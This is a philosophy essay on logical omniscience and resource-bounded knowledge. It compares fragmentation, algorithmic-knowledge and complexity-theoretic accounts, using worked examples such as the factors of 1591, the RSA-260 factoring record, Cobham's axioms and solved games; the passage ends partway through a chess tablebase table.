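| Answering "What are the prime factors of 1591?" | that "1591" names an odd number that isn't a multiple of 5 |

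If she finds the factors, the information in the third row becomes available in the fourth as well. Stalnaker understands deduction in general as bringing fragments together like this. Defenders of the view can then refuse to answer his question with a yes or a no, because she knows the factors for one purpose and not for the other, and the completed table leaves no further question about what she knows.

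### Why a divided mind isn't enough

Soysal accepts that minds can be fragmented, but she doubts that fragmentation explains every failure to see what follows from one's beliefs. Her example is Ola, who is looking for a proof of a theorem. Ola has one task, knows the axioms and the rules of inference, and may even have written them all down before starting. To explain why she hasn't yet found the proof, a defender of fragmentation has to claim that she believes different axioms in different contexts. Nothing in the example supports that claim. The same problem arises for someone who has written down 1591 and knows how to divide but hasn't found its factors.

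Schwarz raises a different objection, that no fragmentation model he knows of explains why people can often combine two or three facts but fail when they need seven or eight. If all eight facts are in the same fragment, the model implies that the person sees everything that follows from them. If each is in its own fragment, she can't combine even two. We could give her 56 overlapping fragments, one for each way of choosing three facts from the eight, but that would build the limit into the model without explaining it.

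Elga and Rayo give a partial answer in a companion paper that treats a train of thought as a series of shifts of attention, each of which makes another batch of obvious information available. A conclusion that needs more shifts is harder to reach. But someone still has to specify which information is obvious and how many shifts a problem needs, and for arithmetic that is close to specifying how long the calculation is.

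Schwarz thinks we need a model of how people store and retrieve information. Stored information may be in the wrong format, for instance, or poorly indexed. With a printed table of all products up to 99 × 99, a reader can look up 43 × 37 by going to row 43 and column 37 and reading off 1591. To find which row and column contain 1591, the reader has to search, unless there is a second table that lists the same information with the products in numerical order. Schwarz isn't sure that a simple general model of storage and retrieval exists, because the failures may depend on details of how a particular mind works.

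For large numbers, though, the details of the mind matter much less. No one could store a table of the products of all 130-digit numbers, in any order, so everyone has to calculate. The question is then how much calculation it takes to multiply and how much it takes to factor.

### Soysal's computational definition

Soysal puts the calculation into the definition. She keeps Stalnaker's idea that mathematical knowledge is about sentences and adapts a model by Joseph Halpern and colleagues of "algorithmic knowledge", which is what an agent's own question-answering procedure correctly answers "yes" to. In her first version, an agent knows that a mathematical sentence is true if and only if two conditions hold:

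- The agent's state carries the information that the sentence is true.
- The agent has an algorithm that reliably outputs "True" when someone asks whether the sentence is true, using no more than some amount R of resources.

The resources can include time, attention and energy, and R can vary with the situation. The algorithm might carry out a calculation or search the agent's memory. If Ola works out 197 × 49 = 9,653 in her head and Pars has memorised it, they both know it, but Ola can also use her algorithm to answer questions that Pars has never met. Knowledge of this kind isn't closed under logical consequence, because an agent can have a quick algorithm for the axioms without having one for the theorems.

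This definition explains why Ola doesn't know the theorem she is trying to prove, without assuming that her mind is divided. It works less well for Stalnaker's example. If we ask someone whether the sentence "The prime factors of 1591 are 37 and 43" is true, she multiplies 37 by 43, makes a few divisions to check that both are prime, and says yes. By the definition, she knew that the sentence was true even before we asked. But she couldn't have told us the factors then, because she got them from our question.

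Soysal offers this definition only as a first pass. She holds that knowledge should be evident in more than yes-or-no answers, and she generalises the definition accordingly. That is surely the right direction, but it brings back Stalnaker's problem, since we must then decide which tasks a person has to manage to count as knowing the factors.

### One family for multiplying, another for factoring

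Aaronson says that when we talk about knowing the answers to these two questions, we really mean knowing how to answer them, and that each belongs to an infinite family of questions. This lets him avoid deciding whether the person knows a single piece of information, an approach he sums up as "fight omniscience with infinity". "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" belongs with all questions of the form "Is a × b equal to N?", which anyone who can multiply quickly can answer. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" belongs with the same question about every N, for which nobody has published a polynomial-time method that runs on ordinary computers. Someone can know a fast way to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor, so a theory of knowledge has no contradiction to remove.

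Aaronson applies the idea to a four-year-old who has never heard of commutativity, the rule that x + y = y + x. If we ask her whether rearranging a stack of books can make it taller, she will answer correctly. He suggests thinking of her as having an algorithm that outputs "true" for any particular case of the rule without looking at x and y. But her algorithm can't handle the general statement that the rule holds for all x and y, and in that sense she doesn't yet know the rule explicitly.

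The access table only records that one question about 1591 is harder than the other, whereas Aaronson's account gives a reason for it, and the reason applies to people and computers alike. However, the reason is much weaker for 1591 than for large numbers. With pencil and paper, she would find a factor by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 37, which is only the twelfth prime. She could also notice that 1591 is 9 less than 1600, so that it is 40^2 − 3^2, or 37 × 43. Aaronson's shortcut for multiplying works just as well in reverse. (This puts 1591 in an easy family too, that of numbers that fall short of a square by a small square, and how to choose between such families is the difficulty of the next case.)

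### Cobham's axioms

If we define knowledge by what people can compute, we may want to add rules, for example that someone who can compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently can also compute f(x) + g(x) efficiently. Aaronson uses Cobham's axioms to show that applying such rules without limit doesn't have to bring back logical omniscience in the form of a being that can compute everything.

The axioms are about functions that take a whole number and return a whole number. In the version Aaronson gives, they are as follows, where |x| is the number of binary digits of x:

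1. Every constant function is efficiently computable, and so is every function that is 0 for all but finitely many inputs. A function of the second kind is a finite look-up table.
2. If f(x) and g(x) are efficiently computable, so is the pair of them, coded as a single number. This lets a function of one number handle several.
3. If f and g are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)).
4. Certain basic functions are efficiently computable. These are addition and multiplication, the length |x|, the functions that take a pair apart, the functions that read or flip a chosen binary digit of x, and the "smash function" 2^(|x|^2).
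5. Suppose f is efficiently computable and f(x) never has more binary digits than x. Then it is also efficient to start from x and apply f repeatedly, once for each time that we can halve a second number k, rounding down, before we reach 1.

For a small function built from these axioms, take the remainder of 2^(2^n) on division by 7. We can find it by starting from 2 and squaring n times, keeping only the remainder each time. To satisfy the length condition in axiom 5, we write the remainder r as 8 + r, so that all seven possible remainders have four binary digits. The squaring step is then this look-up table:

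| Input | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 0 |

For example, 11 stands for the remainder 3. The square of 3 is 9, which leaves 2 when divided by 7, so the table outputs 10. Axiom 1 covers the table. We pair the starting value 10, which stands for 2, with k = 2^n, as axiom 2 allows. Halving 2^n reaches 1 after n steps, so axiom 5 lets us apply the table n times. The values alternate between 12 and 10, and after a thousand steps we have 10. A second look-up table subtracts 8, and axiom 3 lets us combine it with the rest. The answer is 2, the remainder we found earlier for 2^(2^1000).

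We couldn't have used axiom 5 to square without taking remainders, because the square of a number is usually longer than the number. Without the length condition, a thousand squarings would give 2^(2^1000) itself, which is too long to write out. Axiom 4 omits exponentiation for the same reason.

The smash function allows longer computations. If x has 100 binary digits, it gives k = 2^10,000, which we can halve 10,000 times, so axiom 5 allows 10,000 steps. Applying the smash function twice allows about 100 million. With enough applications, we can get as many steps as any given polynomial in the length of x. But each function we build applies smash a fixed number of times, so the number of steps never grows exponentially with the length of x.

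The functions that can be built from the axioms are exactly those a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time. An agent who could compute all of them would be far more capable than any human, but she still couldn't compute functions such as 2^x, whose output is exponentially longer than x.

The theorem is a better explanation of why the axioms avoid omniscience than Aaronson's first one, because it specifies where the limit is. His first explanation is that there are only countably many ways to combine the axioms but uncountably many functions on whole numbers, so the axioms must leave out almost all of them. This is true but doesn't establish much, because the functions a computer could calculate given unlimited time are also countable, and an agent who could calculate all of those would be omniscient by any ordinary standard.

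Cobham's axioms arguably build in polynomial time through the smash function and the length condition. Aaronson agrees that this is a drawback, but says later characterisations avoid it. In the 1990s Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook replaced both devices with a distinction between two kinds of input, so that the result of repeating one step can't be used to set how often another is repeated. They obtained the same functions, as did Daniel Leivant using logic.

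### RSA-260

For 1591, the difference between the two questions is a dozen short divisions, but for RSA-260 it is enormous. RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two primes, from a list of factoring challenges that the company RSA started in 1991. Nobody had published its factors until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". At first he wouldn't say how he had found it, but anyone could check it with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out.

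Lu had used the general number field sieve, the fastest known method for numbers of this size. Like several older methods, it looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N. For 1591, we can start with 41^2 and 49^2, whose remainders have only small prime factors:

- 41^2 leaves 90 = 2 × 3^2 × 5
- 49^2 leaves 810 = 2 × 3^4 × 5

Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 72,900 = 270^2. Dividing 41 × 49 = 2009 by 1591 leaves 418, so 418^2 and 270^2 leave the same remainder. Therefore 1591 divides 418^2 − 270^2 = (418 − 270) × (418 + 270) = 148 × 688. Applying Euclid's algorithm to 148 and 1591 then gives their common factor 37.

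The number field sieve finds its relations in a more elaborate way, using polynomials chosen to suit N, and it needs a very large number of them. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, summarises the technical description that Lu published on 9 September. His programs collected about 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were different. They then had to find a set of relations whose product is a square, which meant solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows. The whole calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day:

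| Stage | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Choosing the polynomials | 643 |
| Collecting relations | 3,813 |
| Combining relations into squares | 467 |

The computation would have taken one processor more than thirteen years, but Lu used enough processors to finish in about two weeks. He put the cost at around $414,000. He used existing mathematics, with Cognition's AI programming agents helping to write and tune the code, and estimated that collecting relations cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best publicly known methods. RSA-250, the previous number in the series to be factored, would have taken a single processor core 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). A member of the team that factored it told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much work.

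The trick with 1600 − 9 would have been hopeless for RSA-260, because its factors are too far apart. Lu's factor is about 4.4 × 10^129 and the other is about 5.0 × 10^129, so someone would have had to try about 10^127 squares a little larger than RSA-260 to find them.

Now take a person with a laptop and a copy of RSA-260, and ask whether she knew its factors before and after Lu's post:

| Account | 2 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
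|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's access view | She had the information but couldn't use it to name the factors | She had the same information and could use it |
| Soysal's first definition, for the sentence "Lu's number divides RSA-260" | Known | Known |
| Aaronson's families | Unknown, since there was no fast method of factoring | Unknown, since there was still no fast method |
| Aaronson's families plus stored truths | Unknown | Known, since she could look the factors up |

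The access view describes the change correctly, but the information it attributes to her does not help explain the change. She had that information on 2 September, as did Lu before he started and anyone else who understood decimal notation. These people differ in how much computation each could do and what each had already stored.

With a limit of one second, Soysal's first definition implies that she already knew on 2 September that Lu's number divides RSA-260, although she had never seen Lu's number. If someone had read it out and asked, she could have used her laptop to answer correctly in much less than a second. The fact that nobody could have asked doesn't change this, because we count people as knowing that 83,190 is composite before anyone asks them, and the definition treats the two sentences alike. She can find the factor 2 of 83,190 as well as check it, but she could only check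 a factor of RSA-260, and a yes-or-no question about a particular factor doesn't test whether she can find one.

Aaronson's families alone give the wrong result for 4 September. Lu's success didn't give anybody a polynomial-time way to factor, yet everyone who read his post could then name the factors of RSA-260. We need the stored truths as well. Cobham's first axiom covers them, since it allows a look-up table containing RSA-260 and its factors. But it allowed the same table on 2 September, when nobody could have written it, so the axioms don't account for the change between the two dates.

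Lu's post didn't help anyone factor other RSA numbers either. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026), Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 in the same month with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors. (As Cook notes in *New RSA number factored*, some RSA numbers are named after their number of decimal digits and others after their number of binary digits. RSA-896 has 270 decimal digits.) Weis had to do another long calculation, whereas somebody who learns a fast method of multiplying can then use it on every number.

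### A fast method that nobody has found

The look-up table is a small case of a general problem that Aaronson raises for his own account. If we model an agent as knowing how to compute every function that Cobham's axioms allow, she can never learn a new polynomial-time algorithm, because she already knows them all. Under this model, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena would have had nothing to discover when they developed the primality test they published in 2002, because the axioms already allowed the function it computes.

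Nobody has proved that factoring can't be done in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, so the axioms may allow it. If they do, the agent in the model already knows how to factor every number, and we would be wrong to use her to explain why people don't.

On 24 November 2026 Aaronson mentioned on his blog that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring method, but said he didn't know how far to believe them. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), he later crossed the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November had nothing to do with RSA. If the rumour had been true and the method practical, the laboratory would have known how to find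 the factors of any RSA number and the rest of us wouldn't, although the mathematics was the same for everyone.

Aaronson allows for this in his reply, saying that someone may have a "latent ability" to compute a function without knowing that she has it. She may not know a suitable algorithm, or she may know one without realising that it computes that function. The agent must have a fast method and know what it computes, so the method's existence alone isn't enough. By this standard, mathematicians didn't know how to test primality in polynomial time in 2001, and outsiders wouldn't have known how to use a method that a laboratory kept to itself.

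Aaronson admits that this calls for a further account of how people know things about algorithms, and of how that account would avoid logical omniscience. This is a large gap, because knowing that a program factors numbers means knowing that, for every N, it prints the prime factors of N. That is a mathematical statement, and it usually follows from the text of the program and the axioms of arithmetic. We wanted to explain how someone can fail to know such consequences, and the reply assumes that she can. Aaronson still counts it as progress, because it lets us explain some failures without the further account. If people can't factor large numbers because no fast method exists, we don't need to say what they know about algorithms. But whether that is the right explanation for factoring depends on an unproved conjecture.

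Someone can have an algorithm and know what it computes without knowing how fast it is. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to search for answers that are easy to check. To factor a number N, his method runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks everything they print until one of them prints primes whose product is N. We can prove that this search always finds the factors, and that it takes polynomial time if any program can factor in polynomial time, because it runs that program among the others.

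So if a polynomial-time method of factoring exists, we already have one in Levin's search, and we know that it factors. Both of Aaronson's requirements would then hold, so we would have known the factors of RSA-260 long before Lu found them. Aaronson could reply that we must also be able to prove that the method is fast, as he requires for known primes. But as with Cramér's conjecture and the next prime after the record, a proof wouldn't make anybody better at finding the answer. If the shortest fast program were a thousand bytes long, Levin's search could need about 10^2408 times as many steps as that program.

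## Deciding that 432,150 is composite

Levin's search treats every number the same way, but people don't. If someone asks whether 432,150 is composite, most of us see that the last digit is 0 and answer yes, because the number must be a multiple of 10.

Aaronson proposes that someone knows the answer to a question if she has a fast method for answering the family of questions it belongs to. He uses 432,150 to raise an objection to his own proposal, which doesn't specify the family. The question of whether 432,150 is composite belongs both to the family "Given a large number N, is N composite?", which people find very hard, and to the family "Given a large number N ending in 0, is N composite?", which they find very easy. We would expect a person to know the answer if she noticed the 0, but not otherwise.

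The AKS test decides both of these families in polynomial time, so polynomial time can't separate them. In a footnote, Aaronson doubts that people can efficiently solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and testing for primes is one of his examples. So "fast" has to mean fast for the person answering.

Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, goes further, arguing that computational complexity makes sense only for infinite families of questions and misses the issue when we ask a single one. His example is Goldbach's conjecture. If it is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and the proof in that system is very short. If it is false, a single even number refutes it. Either way, complexity theory doesn't explain why nobody knows the answer.

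### What recognising costs

Aaronson's repair requires the agent to know a fast algorithm for some generalisation G of the question, and to recognise that the question is of type G. Someone who knows the rule about numbers ending in 0 but hasn't looked at the last digit of 432,150 meets only the first requirement.

Recognising that a question belongs to an easy family can be harder than answering it by the family's method. The question "Is 1591 composite?" belongs to the family "Given a product of two primes, is it composite?", and anyone can answer every question in that family by saying yes without looking at the number. But to recognise that 1591 belongs to the family, a person has to find out that it is a product of two primes, which is more than she needs to know to answer the original question. If we ignored the work of recognising, every question of this kind with the answer "yes"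 would be trivial. We also have to count the tests that fail, because a person who knows a thousand tricks for special numbers may spend longer looking for one that applies than she would have spent dividing.

The repair also seems to lead to a regress. Recognising that 432,150 ends in 0 means knowing the answer to another question, "Does 432,150 end in 0?" By the same definition, she knows that answer only if she has a fast method for some generalisation of the new question and recognises that the question falls under it, and so on. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895, in which a reasoner asks for a further premise to justify each inference and never reaches the conclusion. The usual reply is that a reasoner applies a rule of inference without first having to accept it as another premise.

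The same reply works here. Seeing the 0 only has to lead the person to answer yes, without her first judging that the question is of a certain type. Recognising and answering are then two parts of one procedure, which takes any number N, looks at its last digit, and either answers or stops without an answer. Since this procedure accepts every N, we no longer have to choose a family and can look directly at what it does with 432,150.

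### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi built such a procedure into Hintikka's model in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), and Soysal's definition adapts theirs. *Algorithmic Knowledge* describes Moses's 1988 account of "resource-bounded knowledge" as a precursor.

In their model, an agent is in some local state at each moment. The local state is a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the algorithm that the agent is using and ℓ is its data, including its stored truths. Given a sentence φ and the data ℓ, the algorithm always stops and gives one of three outputs:

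- "Yes" means that the agent knows φ.
- "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, which is not the same as saying that φ is false.
- "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it knows φ.

The model contains two kinds of knowledge. Kφ is Hintikka's kind, and it holds if φ is true in every situation in which the agent would be in the same local state. Xφ is algorithmic knowledge, and the formal clause for it is short:

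> Xφ holds in a situation if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", where (A, ℓ) is the agent's local state in that situation.

This clause doesn't require φ to be true, but a separate condition called soundness ensures that it is. An algorithm A is sound if, for every sentence φ and every situation in which the agent uses A, it outputs "Yes" only when Kφ holds and "No" only when Kφ fails. If an agent's algorithm is sound, Xφ implies Kφ, which in turn implies φ.

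Kφ holds for every mathematical truth φ, as in Hintikka's original model, so a sound algorithm may output "No" only for mathematical falsehoods. Oddly, if an agent has no idea whether some theorem is true, answering "No, I don't know that" counts as a mistake, and the algorithm has to output "?".

Almost every closure principle fails for X. An agent can algorithmically know A and "if A then B" without algorithmically knowing B. It can also algorithmically know "A and B" but not A, or A but not a logically equivalent sentence, and it needn't algorithmically know any truths of logic. Halpern and colleagues accept that X has no interesting laws without some restriction on the algorithms. The most permissive models with impossible worlds are similar. According to *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023), they allow a person to believe "A and B" without believing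 either A or B.

The model also addresses Aaronson's requirement that the agent recognise which method applies. For any sentence, either the trivial algorithm that always outputs "Yes" or the one that always outputs "No" is right about whether the agent knows it. Anyone can run both, so Halpern and colleagues conclude that part of having an algorithm is knowing when to use it. They don't analyse this further knowledge, but stop the regress by including the algorithm A in the agent's local state, so that the model specifies which algorithm the agent uses.

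They treat running time in a similar way. Every algorithm has to finish within one round, the model's unit of time, so a longer computation has to be spread over several rounds. Whoever builds the model sets this limit by choosing the length of a round. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) make a related point in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* about machines that are meant to act with common sense. What such a machine knows depends both on the facts written down in a formal language and on the sort of reasoning we expect of it.

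### An agent with three rules

Consider a toy agent whose algorithm handles sentences of the form "N is composite", where N is a decimal numeral with at least two digits. It applies these rules in order:

1. If the last digit is even or 5, output "Yes".
2. Otherwise, add up the digits. If the sum is a multiple of 3, output "Yes".
3. Otherwise, divide N by 7, 11 and 13. If one of them divides N exactly and is not N itself, output "Yes". If not, output "No" when N is below 289 and "?" when it isn't.

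The limit of 289 is 17^2, and every composite number below it has a prime factor of at most 13. For sentences of any other form, the output is "?". Here is what happens with five numbers:

| N | Last digit | Sum of digits | Remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 1 | 10 | 0 on division by 7 | Yes |
| 1591 | 1 | 16 | 2, 7, 5 | ? |
| 7,919 | 9 | 26 | 2, 10, 2 | ? |
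| 83,190 | 0 | not needed | not needed | Yes |
| 432,150 | 0 | not needed | not needed | Yes |

The algorithm is sound, so by the definition the agent knows that 91, 83,190 and 432,150 are composite. It doesn't know this about 1,591, and it can't tell 1,591 from the prime 7,919. With six more trial divisions, by the primes from 17 to 37, it could output "Yes" for 1,591. With 17 more instead of six, by the primes from 17 to 83, it could output "No" for 7,919, because the next prime is 89 and 89^2 is 7,921, which is greater than 7,919.

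Aaronson contrasts 83,190 with 91. A reader has probably seen before that 91 is composite, but may take some time to remember it. So how quickly we can produce a fact doesn't depend only on whether we have seen it before. The toy agent has seen neither number, and it also takes longer on 91, because it has to go through two rules that don't apply.

The same rules work on much longer numbers. About 81 per cent of hundred-digit numbers have a prime factor of at most 13, and for each of these the agent outputs "Yes" after at most a few hundred single-digit steps. So for most hundred-digit numbers, the agent knows that the number is composite, even though it has no general method for deciding whether a number is composite. To get this result from Aaronson's account, we would have to pick out the family of numbers with a prime factor of at most 13, and nobody would think of that family without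 looking at the agent's rules.

Suppose someone tells the agent that 37 × 43 = 1591, which changes its data but not its algorithm. None of the three rules uses the data, so we add a fourth, which outputs "Yes" for any sentence in memory. The agent then knows that 37 × 43 = 1591 but still doesn't know that 1591 is composite, although few people who understood both sentences would know the first without knowing the second.

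Halpern and colleagues think the distinction between data and algorithm is useful because people can differ in either. An expert at blackjack, for example, may remember cards from earlier rounds and may also have a better way of deciding whether to draw another card. But they say the distinction isn't always obvious. We could count the key to a code as part of the agent's data or as part of its method for reading messages.

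### Answering "yes" to everything

A program that outputs "Yes" for every sentence gives the right answer for 432,150 and runs faster than the toy agent. Under the formal clause, an agent that uses this program has algorithmic knowledge that 432,150 is composite, and also that 7,919 is composite, which is false. Halpern and colleagues accept this and say that X on its own describes belief. It describes knowledge only if the algorithm is sound, and this program isn't.

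However, the program's output for 432,150 is correct. We reject it because of what the program does with other sentences, so we have to decide which other sentences count. Soundness, as defined, covers all of them, which is too strict for people. Parikh cites a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 gave the wrong price for the ball (the right one is 5 cents). These students don't have a sound algorithm for arithmetic, but they surely know that 432,150 is composite.

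Halpern and colleagues mention that one could require soundness only for a chosen set of sentences. But if we choose the set containing "83,190 is composite" and "432,150 is composite", the program that always outputs "Yes" passes. We would again be choosing a family, this time of questions the agent has to answer correctly.

Parikh, who had written about omniscience since *Knowledge and the problem of logical omniscience* (1987), holds that a person's beliefs show in her choices, including whether she answers "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" to a question. She has a stock of sentences she accepts and a procedure that searches it for the sentence in question or its negation. If the procedure finds neither, it tries to derive one of them with the resources she has. Parikh points out that when someone asks whether we know the time, we usually look at our watches instead of saying no.

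On his definition, a person knows φ if φ is true, she acts as though it is true, and in a similar context she would judge it true only if it were true. We can say she knows things while brushing her teeth because we assume she would answer as usual if anyone asked.

The condition about similar contexts excludes a person who says that it is raining whatever the weather, but it doesn't exclude the program that always outputs "Yes". The sentence "432,150 is composite" is true in every context, so nobody can judge it true when it is false. To exclude the program, we have to count questions about other numbers as similar contexts, and then say which numbers. Theories that define knowledge by the reliability of the method behind it face the same problem, which epistemologists call the generality problem, because the method behind a single belief can be described in many ways, some broad and some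 narrow.

One way to choose is to compare a question with all the others that the agent's procedure answers by the same steps. The toy agent decides 432,150 by its first rule, and every number of two or more digits that it decides by that rule is composite. The program that always outputs "Yes" fails because it takes the same step for 7,919, which is prime. A student who gets the price of the ball wrong can still be reliable about last digits, because she uses a different part of her procedure for them. On this approach, the generalisation that Aaronson's agent has to recognise is the one her method depends on.

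The test also detects some lucky answers. Suppose we give the toy agent numerals in base seven without changing its rules. In base seven, 432,150 is 3446625, and the agent outputs "Yes" because the last digit is 5. The output is correct, but in base seven a final 5 doesn't show that a number is a multiple of 5. The same rule also gives "Yes" for the prime 7,919, which is 32042 in base seven.

The test doesn't work on a program that has a separate step for 432,150 with the answer hard-wired into it, because that answer is correct and no other question uses the step.

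### Making the algorithm a set of rules

Aaronson dismisses the idea that knowledge is just a list of sentences because a list doesn't explain how or why anyone knows them. One could make the same objection to algorithmic knowledge, because if A can be any program, then "the agent knows φ" only means that the agent's program outputs "Yes".

In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella answers this by restricting the algorithms. The agent has a set of observations and a set of deduction rules, and it algorithmically knows φ if and only if it can derive φ from its observations using the rules. We could give the toy agent the observation "432,150 has last digit 0" and a rule that derives "N is composite" from "N has last digit 0". The agent could then derive "432,150 is composite" in one step.

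Each rule then gives a law about the agent's knowledge. A rule that leads from A and B to C gives the law that if the agent knows A and B, it knows C. We can use these laws, but not a record of outputs, to explain why the agent knows that 432,150 is composite and to predict what it would know about a number it hasn't yet seen.

Pucella's main example is an eavesdropper who intercepts a coded message and the key that decodes it, but the key is itself encoded with a second code. Her rules let her decode anything for which she has the right key, and separate messages that have been joined together. In Hintikka's sense she already knows that she has the message, since it is inside something she holds. She knows this in the algorithmic sense only when she also intercepts the key to the second code, because she can then decode the first key and use it to decode the message.

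We can also use rules to restore the closure principles we want. With a rule that derives A from "A and B", anyone who knows that 43 and 37 are both prime knows that 43 is prime. Pucella lists rules that cover part of elementary logic and that a computer can apply in time proportional to the length of the problem. More generally, he calls a set of rules local if every conclusion the agent can derive has a derivation built only from expressions that occur in the observations, the conclusion or the rules. There are few enough of these expressions for a computer to search them in polynomial time. The agent's knowledge is then closed under all its rules, but the agent isn't omniscient, because the rules don't include all of logic.

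The laws are much less helpful for explaining why an agent doesn't know something. They show that certain rules are enough to derive a conclusion, but an agent with more rules would obey the same laws and might derive more. Pucella proves that his axioms are complete for agents that have at least the given rules, but not for agents that have exactly those rules. To explain why the toy agent doesn't know that 1591 is composite, we have to examine everything it can do and find that none of it is enough. To explain why no person or machine knows the factors of some large number, we have to consider every set of rules anyone could use in the time available, which is again a question for complexity theory.

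### The same question in other words

The toy agent outputs "Yes" for "432,150 is composite" and "?" for "432,150 is not prime", because its rules cover only sentences of one form. On this account, rewording a question can change whether the agent knows the answer. Halpern and colleagues accept that an algorithm's output may depend on how we write the sentence.

Pucella shows that the choice of logical notation has a similar effect. Logicians often define "A or B" as an abbreviation of "not (not A and not B)". In a logic with that definition, the two are the same sentence, so no agent can know one without knowing the other. To describe a person who accepts the shorter sentence but is puzzled by the longer one, we have to treat "or" as a separate symbol with its own rules.

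Parikh thinks that sensitivity to wording is correct, within limits. In his example, Lois Lane plans to ask Clark Kent about dinner if she sees him. She then sees Superman on her balcony and doesn't ask, because the sentence "I am seeing Clark Kent" isn't in her stock. But if she plans to invite Jack and Jill when she sees them, and she adds "Jill and Jack are in front of me" to her stock, she will invite them, because her procedure easily derives one sentence from the other. Rewording matters only when she can't easily get from one wording to the other, which depends on her skill, mood and energy.

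Parikh argues that we can't make this precise by sorting sentences into groups, where two sentences belong to the same group when people can easily see that they are equivalent. If each sentence in a long series is obviously equivalent to the next, they all have to go into one group, although it may be very hard to see that the first is equivalent to the last. Long calculations, such as the Lucas–Lehmer test of the record prime, produce series of this kind with millions of steps.

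## Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard

Chess also produces long series of easy steps. The rules fit on a few pages and each is easy to apply, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position. Ernst Zermelo argued in 1913 that in a game like chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. The rules determine which of these is true, so in Hintikka's model everyone who knows the rules knows the answer. Most experts expect a draw, and matches between the strongest programs support that expectation, but nobody has proved it.

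Complexity theory seems to explain why. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the number of steps needed for perfect play on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows, increases exponentially with n. This rules out any polynomial-time method, whereas factoring is only conjectured to be hard. An agent who can compute only what Cobham's axioms allow therefore can't play perfectly on boards of every size.

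Aaronson objects to his own proposal on the grounds that an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size of 64 squares. He estimates that perfect play on it would take about 10^60 steps, or about 3 × 10^34 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. But because the board's size is fixed, 10^60 is a constant, and a computation that takes a constant number of steps counts as polynomial time. A definition of knowledge in terms of polynomial time therefore can't explain why someone who knows the rules doesn't also know how to play perfectly.

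### What growth rates predict

Aaronson replies that people raise the same objection to every use of complexity theory. An absurdly large or small constant factor could make a claim about growth rates irrelevant in practice, but experience shows that this is rare. He therefore thinks we can treat growth rates as explanatory until someone shows otherwise, and that critics should commit to a specific alternative. He grants that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute a claim about growth, and he lists the empirical status of such claims among the problems philosophers should work on.

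Checkers (draughts) is a good test of this reply. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an n × n board is as hard as n × n chess, meaning that each problem can be translated into the other in polynomial time. Yet in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta solved checkers on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Anyone who judged chess to be out of reach from growth rates alone would have wrongly concluded that ordinary checkers was out of reach as well. The main difference between the two games is the number of positions, about 5 × 10^20 in checkers and 5 × 10^44 in chess, which growth rates don't show.

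The theorem about chess also doesn't imply anything about the opening position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the problem as whether White has a winning strategy from a given position, which can be any arrangement of the pieces. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof uses specially designed positions on huge boards.

The game of Hex shows that deciding who wins can be much easier from the opening position than from an arbitrary one. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A game can't end in a draw. John Nash saw that the first player can always force a win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy herself, because an extra stone never hurts her. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. This argument works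 on a board of any size, although most theorists believe that no polynomial-time method can decide who wins from an arbitrary Hex position. But the argument doesn't show where the first player should move. On the common 11 × 11 board, people know that she can force a win but can't write out a complete strategy.

Even the exponential bound for chess depends on leaving out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. James Storer showed in 1983 that if larger boards have a similar limit that grows only polynomially with n, a computer can find perfect play with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable with that much memory takes more than polynomial time.

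### Solved games

Growth rates are more useful when we measure them near the case we care about. Endgame tables for chess, called tablebases, record the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds one backwards from the end of the game:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost for that player.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
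3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it can't mark any more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

The work is roughly proportional to the number of positions, which grows quickly with the number of pieces:

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^10 | |
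| 6 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 146 times |
| 7 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 112 times |
| 8 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 90 times |

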